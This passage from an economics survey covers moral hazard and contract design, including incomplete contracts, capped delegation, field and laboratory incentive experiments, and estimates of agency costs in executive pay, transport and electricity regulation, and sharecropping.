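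Honest mistakes also trigger the penalties. If the miller wrongly believes that a high-cost farmer has low costs, they lose a trade worth 18.

When the facts are more complicated, simultaneous reports may not be enough to rule out false equilibria. Laffont and Martimort give an example in which the agent reports first, the principal can challenge him, and he must then choose between two penalties, which reveals the truth. They note a common criticism that a principal deciding whether to challenge a false report has just seen the agent make a foolish move, yet has to trust him to choose sensibly next. In their view, any agency cost in such cases has to come from a further obstacle, such as the parties' inability to commit to a wasteful outcome.

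### Investment and control rights

That inability is the starting point for the theory of incomplete contracts, which Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart set out in 1986 and Hart and John Moore extended in 1990. In their models, the parties cannot write a contract that covers every situation, so they bargain later over the rest. But the contract can specify who owns each asset, and the owner holds residual control rights, the powers to decide whatever the contract leaves open.

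Suppose the farmer can learn to use a grain dryer in a way that makes his crop worth 20 more to the miller. Learning costs him 12, and no court can judge whether he has done it. When he delivers the grain, the two will split equally any gain from trading with each other. If the miller owns the dryer, he can't use his skill without her. He would receive 10 for something that cost him 12, so he doesn't learn, and the pair miss out on a gain of 8. If he owns the dryer, he could take the better grain to another mill, which would pay 16 for the improvement. The miller then has to pay him 16 plus half of the remaining 4, for a total of 18, so he learns.

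Giving the farmer the dryer has a drawback if the miller could also make an investment that depends on it. Say hers would add another 20 on the same terms. If it costs her 8, she will make it whoever owns the dryer, so the farmer should own it. If it costs her 12, only the owner will invest, and they lose 8 either way. This loss of total surplus arises even though neither party has private information or dislikes risk.

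A defender of the reporting scheme would object that the two could report to a court whether the farmer had learned, and set his pay accordingly. Critics reply that the two would renegotiate the penalties that keep the reports honest. The disagreement is therefore about whether people can bind themselves to terms that both will later want to drop. Hart shared the 2016 economics prize with Holmström. Vaitilingam (2016), in *2016 Nobel Prize in Economics*, quotes the committee's chairman, who credited them with tools for analysing how contracts allocate control and decision rights as well as money.

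Grossman and Hart explain ownership by bargaining over investments, whereas Holmström and Milgrom explain it by the difficulty of measurement. In support, Holmström and Milgrom cite research by Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein on electronics firms that chose between employing their own salespeople and using independent representatives. The best predictor of an in-house sales force was how hard managers thought it was to measure each person's sales. Firm-specific training, an investment that a trading partner could exploit, made no significant difference. These results favour the measurement theory in this one trade, although the study did not test Grossman and Hart's model directly.

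### Delegation without payment

In some relationships the principal can't pay the agent based on results. A legislature doesn't pay an agency by the decision, for example, and a judge doesn't pay a jury by the verdict. In these cases the principal can only restrict the agent's choices, a problem Holmström first analysed in 1977.

Suppose a landlord leaves repairs to a steward on a fixed salary. The amount needed each year is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only the steward can see it. He always wants to spend 20 more than is needed, and spending x too much or too little costs her x²/100. If she lets him decide, he overspends by 20 every year, which costs her 4. If she fixes spending at 50 instead, the errors cost her 8.3 a year on average.

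She does better with a cap of 80. When the need is below 60, he spends what he likes and still overspends by 20. When it is above 60, he spends exactly 80, which is the average need in those years and therefore the best single amount for them. Her average cost falls to 2.9. She needs no minimum because he never wants to spend too little.

With a bias of b, the best cap is 100 − b, as long as b is below 50.

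| Steward's bias | Best cap | Cost with the cap | Cost with full freedom | Cost with spending fixed at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 0.9 | 1 | 8.3 |
| 20 | 80 | 2.9 | 4 | 8.3 |
| 30 | 70 | 5.4 | 9 | 8.3 |
| 40 | 60 | 7.5 | 16 | 8.3 |
| 50 | 50 | 8.3 | 25 | 8.3 |

If she knew the need herself, the cost would be zero, so the third column is her agency cost. A steward with a bias of 30 is worse than no steward if she gives him full freedom, but he is still useful under a cap. If his bias is 50, she gains nothing from consulting him.

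A simple cap remains the best rule in many other settings. *Relational delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2007) finds that a cap is best for any smooth distribution of needs if the bias is small. Their *Optimal delegation* (2008) gives more general conditions under which the agent should be free to choose anything within a single range. The landlord may not need to know the bias precisely. According to *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, a principal who is sufficiently averse to large errors should set the same cap for every agent instead of offering different amounts of freedom to different types of agent.

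The best rule can also leave gaps between the permitted decisions, so that the agent can't settle on a convenient compromise. Anesi and Seidmann (2009) find this in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, using a model with a limited number of possible situations. They compare the gaps to a judge's instruction that jurors not convict on a lesser charge merely because the evidence for a more serious one is unclear.

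Gaps are also useful when the agent has to find out the facts for himself. A steward with a bias of 5 who hasn't inspected the buildings would spend 55, the amount he prefers for an average year. If the landlord forbids amounts close to 55, the steward has more reason to inspect the buildings. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, show that the landlord may then prefer a slightly biased steward to an unbiased one. An unbiased steward who hadn't inspected the buildings would spend 50, which is also what she would choose without further information, so forbidding it would hurt her more.

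## Controlled experiments with human workers

The models so far assume that people work harder when they are paid for it and neglect tasks that don't affect their pay. Payroll records are a poor test of this assumption because employers choose pay schemes to suit their workers. If a firm with fast workers pays by the piece, its high output may have little to do with the pay scheme. An experimenter avoids this problem by assigning contracts to workers at random.

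### Tree planters paid by the tree

In British Columbia, firms that replant logged land usually pay planters for each tree. *Piece Rates, Fixed Wages and Incentives* (Shearer 2004) compared this with a fixed daily wage. Nine men chosen at random from one firm each spent half their days on piece rates and half on the fixed wage, for a total of 120 planter-days. They didn't know about the experiment. To explain the fixed wage, the firm told them that it had not yet agreed a price per tree for some of the land.

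The men planted 1,256 trees a day on piece rates and 1,037 on the fixed wage. Allowing for differences between the three blocks of land, piece rates raised output by about 20%, close to the 21% that Harry Paarsch and Shearer had estimated from a similar firm's payroll. The effect ranged from 8% to 31% across the blocks. One man planted 15 more trees a day, and another planted 407 more. The firm checked the quality of the planting and found no difference.

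On the fixed wage, the men still planted five-sixths as many trees as they did on piece rates, although an extra tree earned them nothing. A supervisor was watching them, and they expected to go back to piece rates, so they had something to lose. The experiment therefore compares piece rates with a supervised wage, a smaller change than the one from full incentives to none in the basic model.

### A larger share of the crop in Uganda

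A landlord who takes half the crop also takes half the reward for any extra work. Burchardi, Gulesci and colleagues (2019), in *Moral Hazard*, tested how much this matters by working with BRAC, a development charity. BRAC leased plots to 304 women, most of them young, in 237 Ugandan villages. All the women signed contracts that gave them half the crop. BRAC then raised the share to 75% in some villages, chosen at random. In others it left the share at half and promised a cash payment at harvest, which for some tenants was partly a lottery. A tenant with a larger share also expects more income and faces more risk, and either could change how she farms, so the payments helped separate these effects from the effect of keeping more of each extra unit of crop.

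The researchers measured the crops before harvest, since a tenant who owes part of her crop has a reason to understate its size. Tenants on half shares grew crops worth $95 per plot each season, adjusted for local prices. Those who kept 75% grew $56 more, an increase of 60% (95% confidence interval about 20% to 97%). The cash payments raised output by only $5 on average, which could easily be chance. Tenants promised a safe payment produced $18 more, but the sample was too small to distinguish this reliably from zero or from the effect of the larger share.

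Tenants who kept 75% of the crop used more than twice as much fertiliser and bought 29% more tools. They also grew more of the riskier crops, such as tomatoes and peanuts, but not more beans, the safest crop. In theory, a larger share could encourage or discourage risk-taking, because it increases both the tenant's gains and her exposure to a bad year. Burchardi and colleagues attribute about half of the extra output to additional inputs and most of the rest to risk-taking, though the split depends on what they assume about farming technology. Soil tests after two seasons found no sign that the tenants had exhausted the land.

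For comparison, the linear model predicts that raising a tenant's share from 50% to 75% would raise output by half if output is proportional to effort, because effort in that model is proportional to her share.

| Effect of raising the tenant's share from 50% to 75% | Linear model | Uganda |
|---|---|---|
| Output | +50% | +60% |
| Tenant's income from the crop | +125% | +140% |
| Landlord's income | −25% | −20% |

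Only the first row tests the model, because the other two follow from it by arithmetic. The result fits the model, but the confidence interval is so wide that many other models would fit too. The response was 69% in the main rainy season and 27% in the lesser one. Tenants with more schooling responded more strongly, and the women in the experiment had more schooling than most Ugandan tenant farmers. The researchers roughly estimate that the effect might be 40% smaller for a farmer with average schooling.

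### Quantity at the expense of quality

BRAC's tenants could raise their measured output only by growing more crops, but factory workers can often raise theirs by being careless. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) studied 126 workers in five Chinese factories that made clocks, alarms and GPS devices. The workers received a bonus, worth about 40% of base pay, for producing above a target. Managers checked quality only lightly and couldn't trace a faulty unit to the person who made it, but the researchers could because they had hired inspectors to examine every unit in secret.

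| Effect of the bonus | Output per hour | Defect rate |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | +16.2% | +72.4% |
| Workers normally on a flat wage | +29.0% | +97.0% |
| Workers normally on piece rates | +3.7% | No significant change |

Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts this pattern when two tasks compete for attention. The workers on piece rates already had a reason to work fast, so the bonus changed little for them. When Hong and colleagues published the study in 2018, they again found a significant loss of quality only among workers on a flat wage.

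Whether this left the factories worse off depends on how common defects were and how much harm each one did. Suppose that 2% of units were defective before the bonus (an invented figure). For every 100 units they used to make, flat-wage workers would now make about 26 more sound units and 3 more defective ones. Leaving aside the cost of the bonus, the firm would be worse off only if the harm from a defective unit were more than eight times the benefit from a sound one.

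A letter that encouraged the workers but offered no payment also raised output, by 9%, and the effect lasted throughout the experiment. An experimenter who compares a new bonus with ordinary working conditions may therefore be measuring the effect of attention as well as the effect of the money.

Workers seem to protect quality when someone can see it. In an earlier experiment at one of the same factories, Hossain and John List offered bonuses for quantity on tasks whose quality managers could observe, and found no loss of quality. Hong and colleagues describe a similar contrast among academic referees whom a journal paid to report on time. The referees' recommendations to the editor, who knew their identities, got no worse, but their comments to the authors, who did not, became slightly shorter. Experiments in Kenya and India also offer some reassurance to critics of paying teachers by test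 scores, since pupils improved on what the schemes rewarded and did no worse on the other measures the researchers collected.

Rewarding people for beating their colleagues gives them another way to raise their measured performance without doing more work. *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* describes a field experiment in which more than 80 callers made over 6,500 calls to donors. Pay based on relative performance raised output compared with a fixed wage, but it also led to considerable cheating and sabotage.

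### Testing the basic models in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can follow the models more closely because the experimenter sets the cost of effort and decides what a contract can depend on. In Hoppe and Schmitz (2018), *Hidden Action and Outcome Contractibility*, 754 participants negotiated one-time contracts. In some treatments, the contract could specify the agent's effort. In others, effort was hidden, and the contract could depend either on the outcome or on neither effort nor outcome.

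When the contract could depend on the outcome, most participants agreed on terms that made effort worthwhile for the agent. The rest did not, and the theory leaves out this cost because it assumes that the parties find the best contract. Letting participants talk to each other helped. When the contract could not depend on the outcome, a principal could only pay a generous wage and hope for effort in return. An earlier version of the study by Schmitz and Hoppe reports that participants who couldn't communicate usually avoided relying on such generosity.

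Hoppe and Schmitz (2013), in *Do Sellers Offer Menus of Contracts to Separate Buyer Types?*, tested the miller's problem with the roles reversed. The seller is the principal, and only the buyer knows how much he values the goods. Theory predicts that the seller will offer a menu of contracts, and that the buyer's private information will reduce total surplus only when his valuation is low.

The behaviour of 954 participants largely matched these predictions. But private information sometimes increased total surplus when the buyer's valuation was high, which the theory rules out. This is probably because people turn down very unequal offers even when they would gain by accepting. A seller who knows the buyer's valuation can try to take the whole surplus, but the buyer may then refuse. If she doesn't know it, she has to leave him a rent, and he is more likely to accept. The rent, which in the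 model is only a cost to the principal, can therefore also prevent lost trades.

### When monitoring and control reduce effort

In 2002 Daniel Nagin and colleagues reported an experiment in call centres whose employees raised money by telephone. The employees earned more for successful calls, so they had a reason to claim pledges nobody had made. The researchers varied how much of this cheating the company appeared to detect. Many employees cheated more when detection seemed less likely, as agency models predict. A substantial proportion did not, and how employees responded was related to how well they felt the company treated them.

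A principal whose employees would mostly be honest anyway gains less from each check on them than the audit models suggest, and she may even lose if checks offend the honest ones. When pay, fines or supervision weaken the motives people already had, economists call it crowding out. For example, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported in 2000 that parents at Israeli day-care centres collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a small fine for lateness.

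Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested the effect of control in a laboratory in 2006. An agent has 120 units of money and can give any amount to a principal, who receives double that amount. Before he decides, the principal can leave him free or require him to give at least 10. A selfish agent would give 0 if free and 10 if controlled, so under standard theory she should control him. But many agents gave less when controlled, enough that principals earned more on average by leaving them free.

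Control can have such a hidden cost and still benefit the principal. Suppose that, of ten agents left free, four would give nothing and six would give 30 each, for a total of 180. If the principal imposes the minimum of 10, the four selfish agents give 40 between them. She then gains from control unless the other six cut their gifts by more than about 22%, to below 23.3 each.

Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated the original study's version with a minimum of 10. They again observed hidden costs but called their replication unsuccessful. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012), in *Hidden costs of control*, ran four further repetitions with 476 participants, using minimums of 5 and 10. They largely confirmed that hidden costs exist but, contrary to the original study, found that these costs were usually too small to undermine the incentive significantly.

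So the disagreement is about the size of the effect, which depends on who the agents are. A principal with many generous agents has more to lose by controlling them. In the laboratory game, the principal also cannot explain why she wants a minimum, and she never meets the agent again. An employer who introduces an audit can explain it, but any resentment may last for years.

### Bonuses that nobody can enforce

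*Fairness and Contract Design* (Fehr, Klein and Schmidt, 2007) presents a more serious challenge to the standard advice. In the experiment, undergraduates in Munich played principals and agents, and some principals could choose between two contracts. An explicit incentive contract could fine the agent for shirking. A bonus contract promised a bonus for satisfactory work, but the principal was free not to pay it. If everyone is selfish, the principal never pays the bonus, and the agent, expecting this, does as little as he can.

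Yet most principals offered the bonus, and both principals and agents earned more with it than with the enforceable contract (Karakostas, Sonntag and Zizzo, 2015). A third kind of contract, with a generous wage paid in advance, did worse than the enforceable one, so trust helped only when the principal paid after the work was done.

Fairness can explain the difference even if most people are selfish. Suppose a landlord can see whether her tenant takes care but can't prove it in court, care costs him 10, and 40% of people are fair-minded. A fair-minded landlord will pay a careful tenant a promised bonus of 30, and a selfish one will pay nothing. A tenant who doesn't know which kind of landlord he has can expect 12 on average, which is more than care costs him, so he takes care even if he is selfish. If the landlord instead pays a high wage in advance, only the 40% of tenants who are fair-minded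 will repay it with care, because the wage gives selfish tenants no incentive.

Fehr and Schmidt, in *Fairness and Incentives in a Multitask Principal-Agent Model*, extended the experiment to two tasks, only one of which a contract could reward. Almost all the agents on piece rates neglected the other task. Agents who might receive a discretionary bonus worked hard on both, and many principals rewarded them well. Holmström and Milgrom's solution to this problem was a flat wage, but a principal who can see both tasks may do better with a discretionary bonus.

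Karakostas and colleagues object that the agents may have worked less because they saw the threat of a fine as hostile or distrustful. They suggest that offering a share of the revenue might not provoke the same reaction. The experiment therefore shows that a voluntary bonus can beat a contract with fines, but not that it beats every enforceable contract. Combining a bonus with an enforceable contract might not help, since an earlier paper by Fehr, Klein and Schmidt found that explicit incentives significantly weaken the effect of a voluntary bonus.

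The bonus also requires the principal to see what the agent has done. Because it doesn't require a court to see this too, it is an alternative to the elaborate schemes of paired reports. It is much less useful to a landlord who sees only the harvest, since the harvest depends partly on her tenant's luck.

### From a trial to a better contract

An employer who tests a new bonus usually compares it with the old pay scheme and keeps the better of the two. *A/B Contracts* (Georgiadis and Powell, 2022) shows how the employer can also use the results to identify a third, untried contract.

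Suppose an agent's output is worth 0, 50 or 100, and he doesn't mind risk. His employer currently pays him 0, 10 or 20 for these results. In a trial she raises each payment by a fifth, and the chance of each result changes as follows.

| | Output 0 | Output 50 | Output 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance under current contract | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Chance in the trial | 36% | 40% | 24% |
| Current pay | 0 | 10 | 20 |
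| Pay in the trial | 0 | 12 | 24 |
| Improved pay | 0 | 8 | 24 |

In the trial, extra effort shifted 4 percentage points of probability from the worst result to the best. That shift is worth 0.8 to the agent under the current contract (4% of 20) and 0.96 in the trial. Any other contract that makes it worth 0.96 should produce the same effort. The contract in the last row does this and pays less for the middle result, whose probability doesn't depend on effort.

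The employer makes 32 on average under the current contract, 33.4 in the trial and 35 under the improved contract. The agent has no reason to object, because he would still earn 8 on average if he worked no harder than before.

If the agent disliked risk, the employer would also need to know how much he values each extra unit of money, and Georgiadis and Powell assume she knows this. The reasoning in the example also holds only if every incentive draws out the same kind of effort. In the Chinese factories, a trial that recorded only quantity would have missed the rise in defects, and a contract based on that trial could have led to even more of them. Predictions are also more reliable for contracts similar to those in the trial.

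Georgiadis and Powell checked their method on a study by Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope, which had tried many incentive schemes on the same task. The recommended contracts pay a minimum until output reaches a cutoff, then pay more as output rises, much like the option-like contracts that Azevedo and Wolff calculated from theory. The employer could cap the largest payments with almost no loss of profit, because agents rarely earn them.

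### How far these contracts are from first best

A principal can use a trial to find a more profitable contract without learning how much she still loses to hidden effort. To calculate that loss, she would need to know the agent's cost of effort and what he would do if she could observe his effort. Hoppe and Schmitz could compare hidden with verifiable effort because they controlled the rules of their experiment. Researchers working in a forest or a field have to infer the cost of effort from behaviour.

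Shearer did this for the tree planters. The estimated cost of effort rises roughly as effort to the power of 2.5, not far from the square that the linear model assumes. Shearer then calculated the lowest fixed wage that would have kept the men planting at the pace they chose on fixed wages. This was $200 a day, compared with the $217 they received. At $200, each tree would cost the firm 19.1 cents, against 18.6 cents on piece rates.

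Piece rates raise output by a fifth, but giving them up would raise the cost per tree by only 2.7%, because planters who work less hard will accept lower pay. The estimate assumes that supervision and the job market wouldn't change, and a permanent switch might drive away the fastest planters. It also compares two contracts that the firm could use, so it doesn't measure how far either falls short of the first best.

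For Uganda, the linear model can estimate the missing figures. If risk is ignored, a tenant who keeps half the crop and pays no fee produces 75% of the first-best surplus, and one who keeps three-quarters produces 94%. If the landlord can set only the crop share, she does best by taking half, which gives her half of the first-best surplus. The tenant receives a quarter as rent, and the remaining quarter is lost. These figures depend on the model because no tenant in the experiment kept the whole crop and nobody measured how much the women minded the extra work.

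The experiment suggests that the half share could be improved. Burchardi and colleagues estimate that raising the tenant's share to 75% costs the landlord about $10 a season and is worth $45 to $55 to a moderately risk-averse tenant, before subtracting the burden of any extra work. If that burden is modest, a 75% share with a fixed fee of $20 paid to the landlord would leave both better off. The women on half shares had average cash savings of about $122 before the experiment, so many could have paid the fee even after a poor harvest.

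## How large the costs are in firms, farms and regulated industries

Economists estimate an agency cost by fitting a model to records of pay and results, then using the model to calculate what would have happened if the principal had seen everything. They need a model because no records exist for that case.

### Working back from a contract

Suppose an economist has the accounts of the landlord and her risk-averse tenant. Four harvests in five are good. The tenant receives 20.6 after a good harvest, worth 100, and pays a fine of 7.5 after a poor one, worth 40. The economist has never seen a neglected field and doesn't know what care costs the tenant, but can still estimate both:

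1. Assume a dislike of risk, say r = 0.05, and convert the two payments into utility. They come to 15 and −10.
2. Assume that the tenant is only just willing to accept the contract. His average utility from pay, which is 10, must then equal his cost of care.
3. Assume that the landlord uses the smallest gap in pay that makes him take care. A gap of 25 and a cost of 10 imply that care raises the chance of a good harvest by 40 percentage points, so a neglected field does well 40% of the time.
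4. Calculate the outcomes that nobody has observed. A landlord who could see the tenant's care would pay 12.5 instead of 15 on average, so the agency cost is 2.5. If she paid a flat wage and he neglected the field, the harvest would be worth 24 less.

With r = 0.03 in the first step, the same accounts would give an agency cost of 1.5 and a loss from neglect of 27. If the landlord were paying a larger bonus than necessary, the third step would understate how much care adds to the harvest.

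Researchers usually have records of many contracts and performance levels, so they can estimate risk aversion instead of assuming it. Most studies of executives still need the second and third steps, in which researchers treat the observed contract as the best one available.

### How closely executives' pay follows results

Jensen and Murphy (1990), in *Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives*, estimated that a chief executive's wealth changes by $3.25 for every $1,000 change in shareholders' wealth. The figure includes pay, options, shares and the risk of dismissal. At that rate, a chief executive who wastes $1 million of the company's money loses $3,250. They suggested that political pressure inside and outside the firm keeps pay from following performance more closely.

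The same rate looks less trivial in a large firm. If a company worth $5 billion gains 10%, its chief executive gains about $1.6 million. Hall and Liebman (1998), in *Are CEOs Really Paid Like Bureaucrats?*, found a strong link between pay and performance in the largest American companies, almost all of it through the shares and options that executives already held. In the working paper, they calculated that moving from median share performance to the 70th percentile made the typical chief executive $1.8 million richer. By 1994, a 1% rise in the firm's value went with a 3.9% rise in pay, compared with 1.2% in 1980.

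Hall and Liebman did not claim that the link between CEO pay and firm performance was strong enough. NBER's *CEO Pay is Linked to Firm Performance Via Stock Options* (1998) points out that options also often reward executives for a rise in the whole market, from which shareholders learn nothing about the executives' work.

Neither measure is an agency cost. Margiotta and Miller (2000), in *Managerial Compensation and the Cost of Moral Hazard*, object that a small stake may be enough to stop a manager from doing something disastrous. If so, a stake of $3.25 per $1,000 could be a sign that incentives are cheap to provide.

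### The risk premium and the loss without incentives

Margiotta and Miller therefore estimated the costs directly, from the pay of the top three executives in aerospace, chemical and electronics firms. They first estimated how a firm's returns, after removing movements in the overall market, vary when its managers work in the shareholders' interest. They then looked for managers' preferences and a pattern of returns under self-interested management that would together make the observed pay the best possible contract. Since they never observed managers neglecting the shareholders, they inferred the effects of neglect from how sharply pay fell after bad results.

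In 1967 dollars, the risk premium for a chief executive was between $174,000 and $233,000 a year. Without incentives, the typical firm would have lost between $85 million and $263 million.

Gayle and Miller (2009), in *Has Moral Hazard Become a More Important Factor in Managerial Compensation?*, repeated the exercise for the same industries in two periods. The figures are annual averages in millions of 2000 dollars.

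| | Chief executive's risk premium, 1944–78 | Same, 1993–2003 | Firm's loss without incentives, 1944–78 | Same, 1993–2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerospace | 0.5 | 10.4 | 14 | 180 |
| Chemicals | 0.5 | 3.0 | 33 | 160 |
| Electronics | 0.3 | 4.9 | 17 | 231 |

The agency cost is the risk premium, because shareholders who could see the manager's work would pay a fixed salary and save the premium. They would lose the larger figure if they paid a fixed salary without seeing the work.

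The loss from neglect and the risk premium differ so much because the loss depends on how much money the manager controls, while the premium depends on how tempting neglect is and how clearly results reveal it. If the landlord's crop doubled in value, careless farming would cost her 48 instead of 24, but the tenant's risk premium would stay at 2.5 as long as care was no more trouble than before. Gayle and Miller estimate that in the later period a chief executive would have valued the freedom to pursue personal goals at $3 million to $4 million a year. The pay contract has to outweigh that temptation, which is far smaller than the firm's possible loss.

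Gayle and Miller find that managers of firms with more assets have more to gain by departing from shareholders' interests, and average assets rose sixfold between the two periods. They conclude that managers' pay, excluding the risk premium, grew only as fast as national income per person. They estimate that the premium accounts for all of the growth in executive pay beyond that rate.

I would trust the premium more than the loss. For the older period, Gayle and Miller put the loss from neglect at 2% to 6% of a firm's value a year, while Margiotta and Miller, using data from the same source, put it at 20% to 35%. The premium has weaknesses too, since Margiotta and Miller's estimate of risk aversion is too imprecise to rule out zero. Both studies also assume that managers cannot secretly insure themselves against a fall in the share price, and that boards impose only as much risk as incentives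 require. If boards grant too many options, the estimates will overstate the incentive problem.

The tests in *Generalized Moral Hazard Models of Managerial Compensation* reject a model of executive pay with hidden action alone, but not one in which managers also have private information. Some of what looks like a risk premium may therefore have another cause.

### Paying a firm that knows its own costs

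A regulator faces both problems at once. A firm's costs may be high because its task is difficult or because its managers aren't trying. Suppose a city hires a bus company whose costs, without good management, are equally likely to be 100 or 110. Good management would reduce either figure by 10, but the managers would have to be paid 4 to make up for the extra effort. If the city sees a cost of 100, it can't tell whether the company has a hard job and good management or an easy job and lazy management.

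| Contract | City pays on average | Excess over full information | Form of the excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 99 | 0 | |
| Reimburse all costs | 105 | 6 | Lost surplus |
| Fixed price of 104 | 104 | 5 | Rent |
| Choice of reimbursement or a fixed price of 94 | 102 | 3 | Lost surplus |
| Reimburse costs, plus 4 if they are 100 or 8 if they are 90 | 101 | 2 | Rent |

Managers have no reason to cut costs under full reimbursement, often called a cost-plus contract. A fixed price gives them full incentive to cut costs, but it has to be high enough for the company with the harder job, so the other company makes a profit of 10. The last contract is the best, and its excess of 2 is the agency cost. Laffont and Tirole solved the general version of this problem in 1986.

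Frank Wolak's 1994 study of Californian water utilities assumed that regulators were already using the best contract, of the kind Baron and Myerson had derived. Under such a contract, each level of private cost goes with a particular price, so Wolak could infer the firms' costs from their prices and estimate the effects of their private information. But Abito (2020) points out in *Measuring the Welfare Gains from Optimal Incentive Regulation* that this assumption rules out any finding that the regulator should have offered a different contract.

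### Buses in France

Gagnepain and Ivaldi (2002), in *Incentive regulatory policies*, dropped that assumption. They studied 59 French urban transport networks from 1985 to 1993, each run under a cost-plus or fixed-price contract. They took the contracts as given and assumed that operators respond as theory predicts, making no effort to cut costs under cost-plus and the efficient effort under a fixed price. They could then use the operators' costs to estimate how efficient each network is and how burdensome effort is, and calculate from these estimates how each city would fare under other contracts.

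They measure total welfare, which includes passengers and operators as well as the city's budget. A franc of public money counts as about 1.40 francs on average, because raising it through taxes has costs of its own. The table gives some of their results in millions of francs a year. The "uninformed" regulator knows only the range of efficiency found across all the networks.

| City | Current contract | Shortfall from first best | Gain from an uninformed regulator's best contract |
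|---|---|---|---|
| Bordeaux | Cost-plus | 32.9 | 24.8 |
| Rennes | Cost-plus | 11.2 | 7.4 |
| Cannes | Cost-plus | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Toulouse | Fixed price | 6.2 | −3.2 |
| Metz | Fixed price | 1.1 | −0.8 |
| Lille | Fixed price | 0.0 | −11.5 |

For the seven cost-plus cities that Gagnepain and Ivaldi list, the shortfalls total 78 million francs. Better contracts would recover 54 million of this, or 69%, even if the regulators had no specific information about their own operators. The remaining 24 million is the agency cost for a regulator with that little information.

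Lille already does better than an uninformed regulator could. Gagnepain and Ivaldi infer that cities with fixed-price contracts know enough about their operators to leave them little profit. But the near-zero shortfall is partly due to the model's assumption that a fixed price produces efficient effort, which leaves operators' profit as almost the only possible source of loss.

They also assume that cities did not choose contracts according to their operators' efficiency. Only about 1% of arrangements changed type during the nine years, and the estimated efficiency of operators did not differ significantly between the two types. In their model, average costs are about 4% lower under fixed prices. Gagnepain and Ivaldi estimated the difference at 12.1% in a later study that explained the choice of contract by local politics.

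### Electricity in the United States

An American electric utility under traditional regulation alternates between the two contracts. In a rate case, the regulator sets prices to cover the utility's reported costs. Prices then stay roughly fixed until the next rate case, and the utility keeps whatever it saves in the meantime. Abito found that between 1988 and 1999, fuel efficiency at utilities with coal-fired plants was more than 4% lower in rate-case years.

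Abito uses this pattern to separate efficiency from effort. If a utility makes no effort during a rate case, its costs in that year show its inherent efficiency. The fall in costs afterwards shows how much effort it makes when it can keep the savings, and therefore how burdensome that effort is. In the estimates, utilities differ widely in efficiency, with a long tail of very inefficient ones.

Abito then calculated the gain in total welfare from replacing full reimbursement with other contracts.

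| Contract | Gain per year | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed price for everyone | $368 million | 54% |
| Choice of fixed price or reimbursement | About $446 million | 65% |
| Best possible contract | $686 million | 100% |

The full gain is equivalent to an 11% cut in electricity prices. A single fixed price would make every utility work efficiently, but it would have to cover the costs of the least efficient one, so the others would collect large rents. When utilities can choose between reimbursement and a fixed price, the least efficient quarter choose reimbursement and the rest accept a fixed price much lower than the single one. This is the same kind of menu as the bus company's, on a larger scale, and a regulator could run it without designing a separate contract for every level of efficiency.

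A better contract could recover the $686 million, so it is not an agency cost. Even under the best contract, production and clean-up cost $203 million a year more than they would with first-best effort. An extra 190,000 tons of sulphur dioxide adds $19 million, at Abito's assumed damage of $100 a ton. The agency cost in total welfare is therefore at least $222 million a year, before counting the social cost of the rents.

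These figures assume that raising a dollar of public money costs society an extra 30 cents. With other values, the gain from the best contract ranges from $578 million to $1.06 billion. The starting point, in which utilities never make an effort, is also a little too pessimistic, because they make some between rate cases. Only 26 firms had two complete rate cases in the period, so the results depend heavily on the assumed form of the cost function.

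### Windscreens and shared crops

In 1994 and 1995, Safelite, an American company that replaces car windscreens, moved its installers from hourly wages to piece rates with a guaranteed minimum. Edward Lazear's *Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000) used the company's records to follow individual workers through the change. Output per worker rose by 44%. About half of this increase came from the same people working around 22% faster. Most of the rest came from faster workers joining the firm, and possibly from fewer of the best ones leaving.

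A firm that judged the piece rate only by its effect on existing staff would have missed half the benefit. The piece rate appeals most to workers who know they are fast, so it also partly solves a problem of hidden knowledge. The 22% effect on existing staff is close to Shearer's estimate for tree planters, which also left out any change in who took the job.

A worker who stayed also earned about 10% more, so the labour cost of each windscreen fell by roughly a tenth. Profits rose too. These results show the gain from replacing one contract with another, but not how far piece rates fall short of the first best. Attributing the whole change to pay also assumes that nothing else altered the workers' speed at the same time, although the company introduced piece rates gradually, which makes a coincidence less likely.

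Radwan Ali Shaban's 1987 study of Indian villages compared plots that a household owned with plots that the same household sharecropped, which removes differences in skill between owners and tenants. Output per acre was about a third higher on the owned land, but about half of that gap reflected better soil and irrigation, leaving a difference of 16%. Plots rented for a fixed sum, where the tenant keeps all of any extra crop, did about as well as owned ones.

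In the linear model, a tenant who keeps half the crop makes only half the efficient effort. In the villages Shaban studied, sharecropped land produced about 86% as much as comparable owned land. The loss may have been smaller than the model predicts because landlords supervised their tenants or threatened not to renew the lease, neither of which is in the model.

The loss of surplus is even smaller than the loss of output. If output is proportional to effort, and the cost of effort is proportional to the square of effort, producing 14% too little wastes only about 2% of the first-best surplus, because the missing work would have been worth little more than it cost. At half the efficient effort, the waste would be 25%. These percentages depend on the assumed cost of effort, which Shaban's comparison doesn't measure.

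### When riskier work has stronger incentives

The linear model also predicts that principals will give weaker incentives where results depend more on luck. In 1999, Rajesh Aggarwal and Andrew Samwick found this pattern among American executives. But Canice Prendergast reviewed the evidence in *The Tenuous Trade-off between Risk and Incentives* (2002), including studies of sharecroppers and franchisees, and found that incentives were often unrelated to luck or stronger where luck mattered more.

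Prendergast's explanation is that uncertainty changes who makes the decisions. When the weather is the same every year, a landlord knows when her tenant should sow and harvest, so she can give him instructions, check that he follows them and pay him a wage. If the weather is unpredictable, only the tenant knows what to do each day, so she has to leave the decisions to him. The crop is then the best guide to whether he made them well.

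Riskier jobs may also be ones in which effort achieves more. If each unit of effort adds b to the harvest instead of 1, the best share in the linear model becomes

α = 1/(1 + rcv/b²)

Doubling both b and the standard deviation of the harvest leaves the share unchanged. Something similar may have happened in aerospace, where Gayle and Miller found that returns became less volatile between the two periods but the chief executive's risk premium rose twentyfold. The firms had grown, and so had their managers' opportunities to serve themselves.

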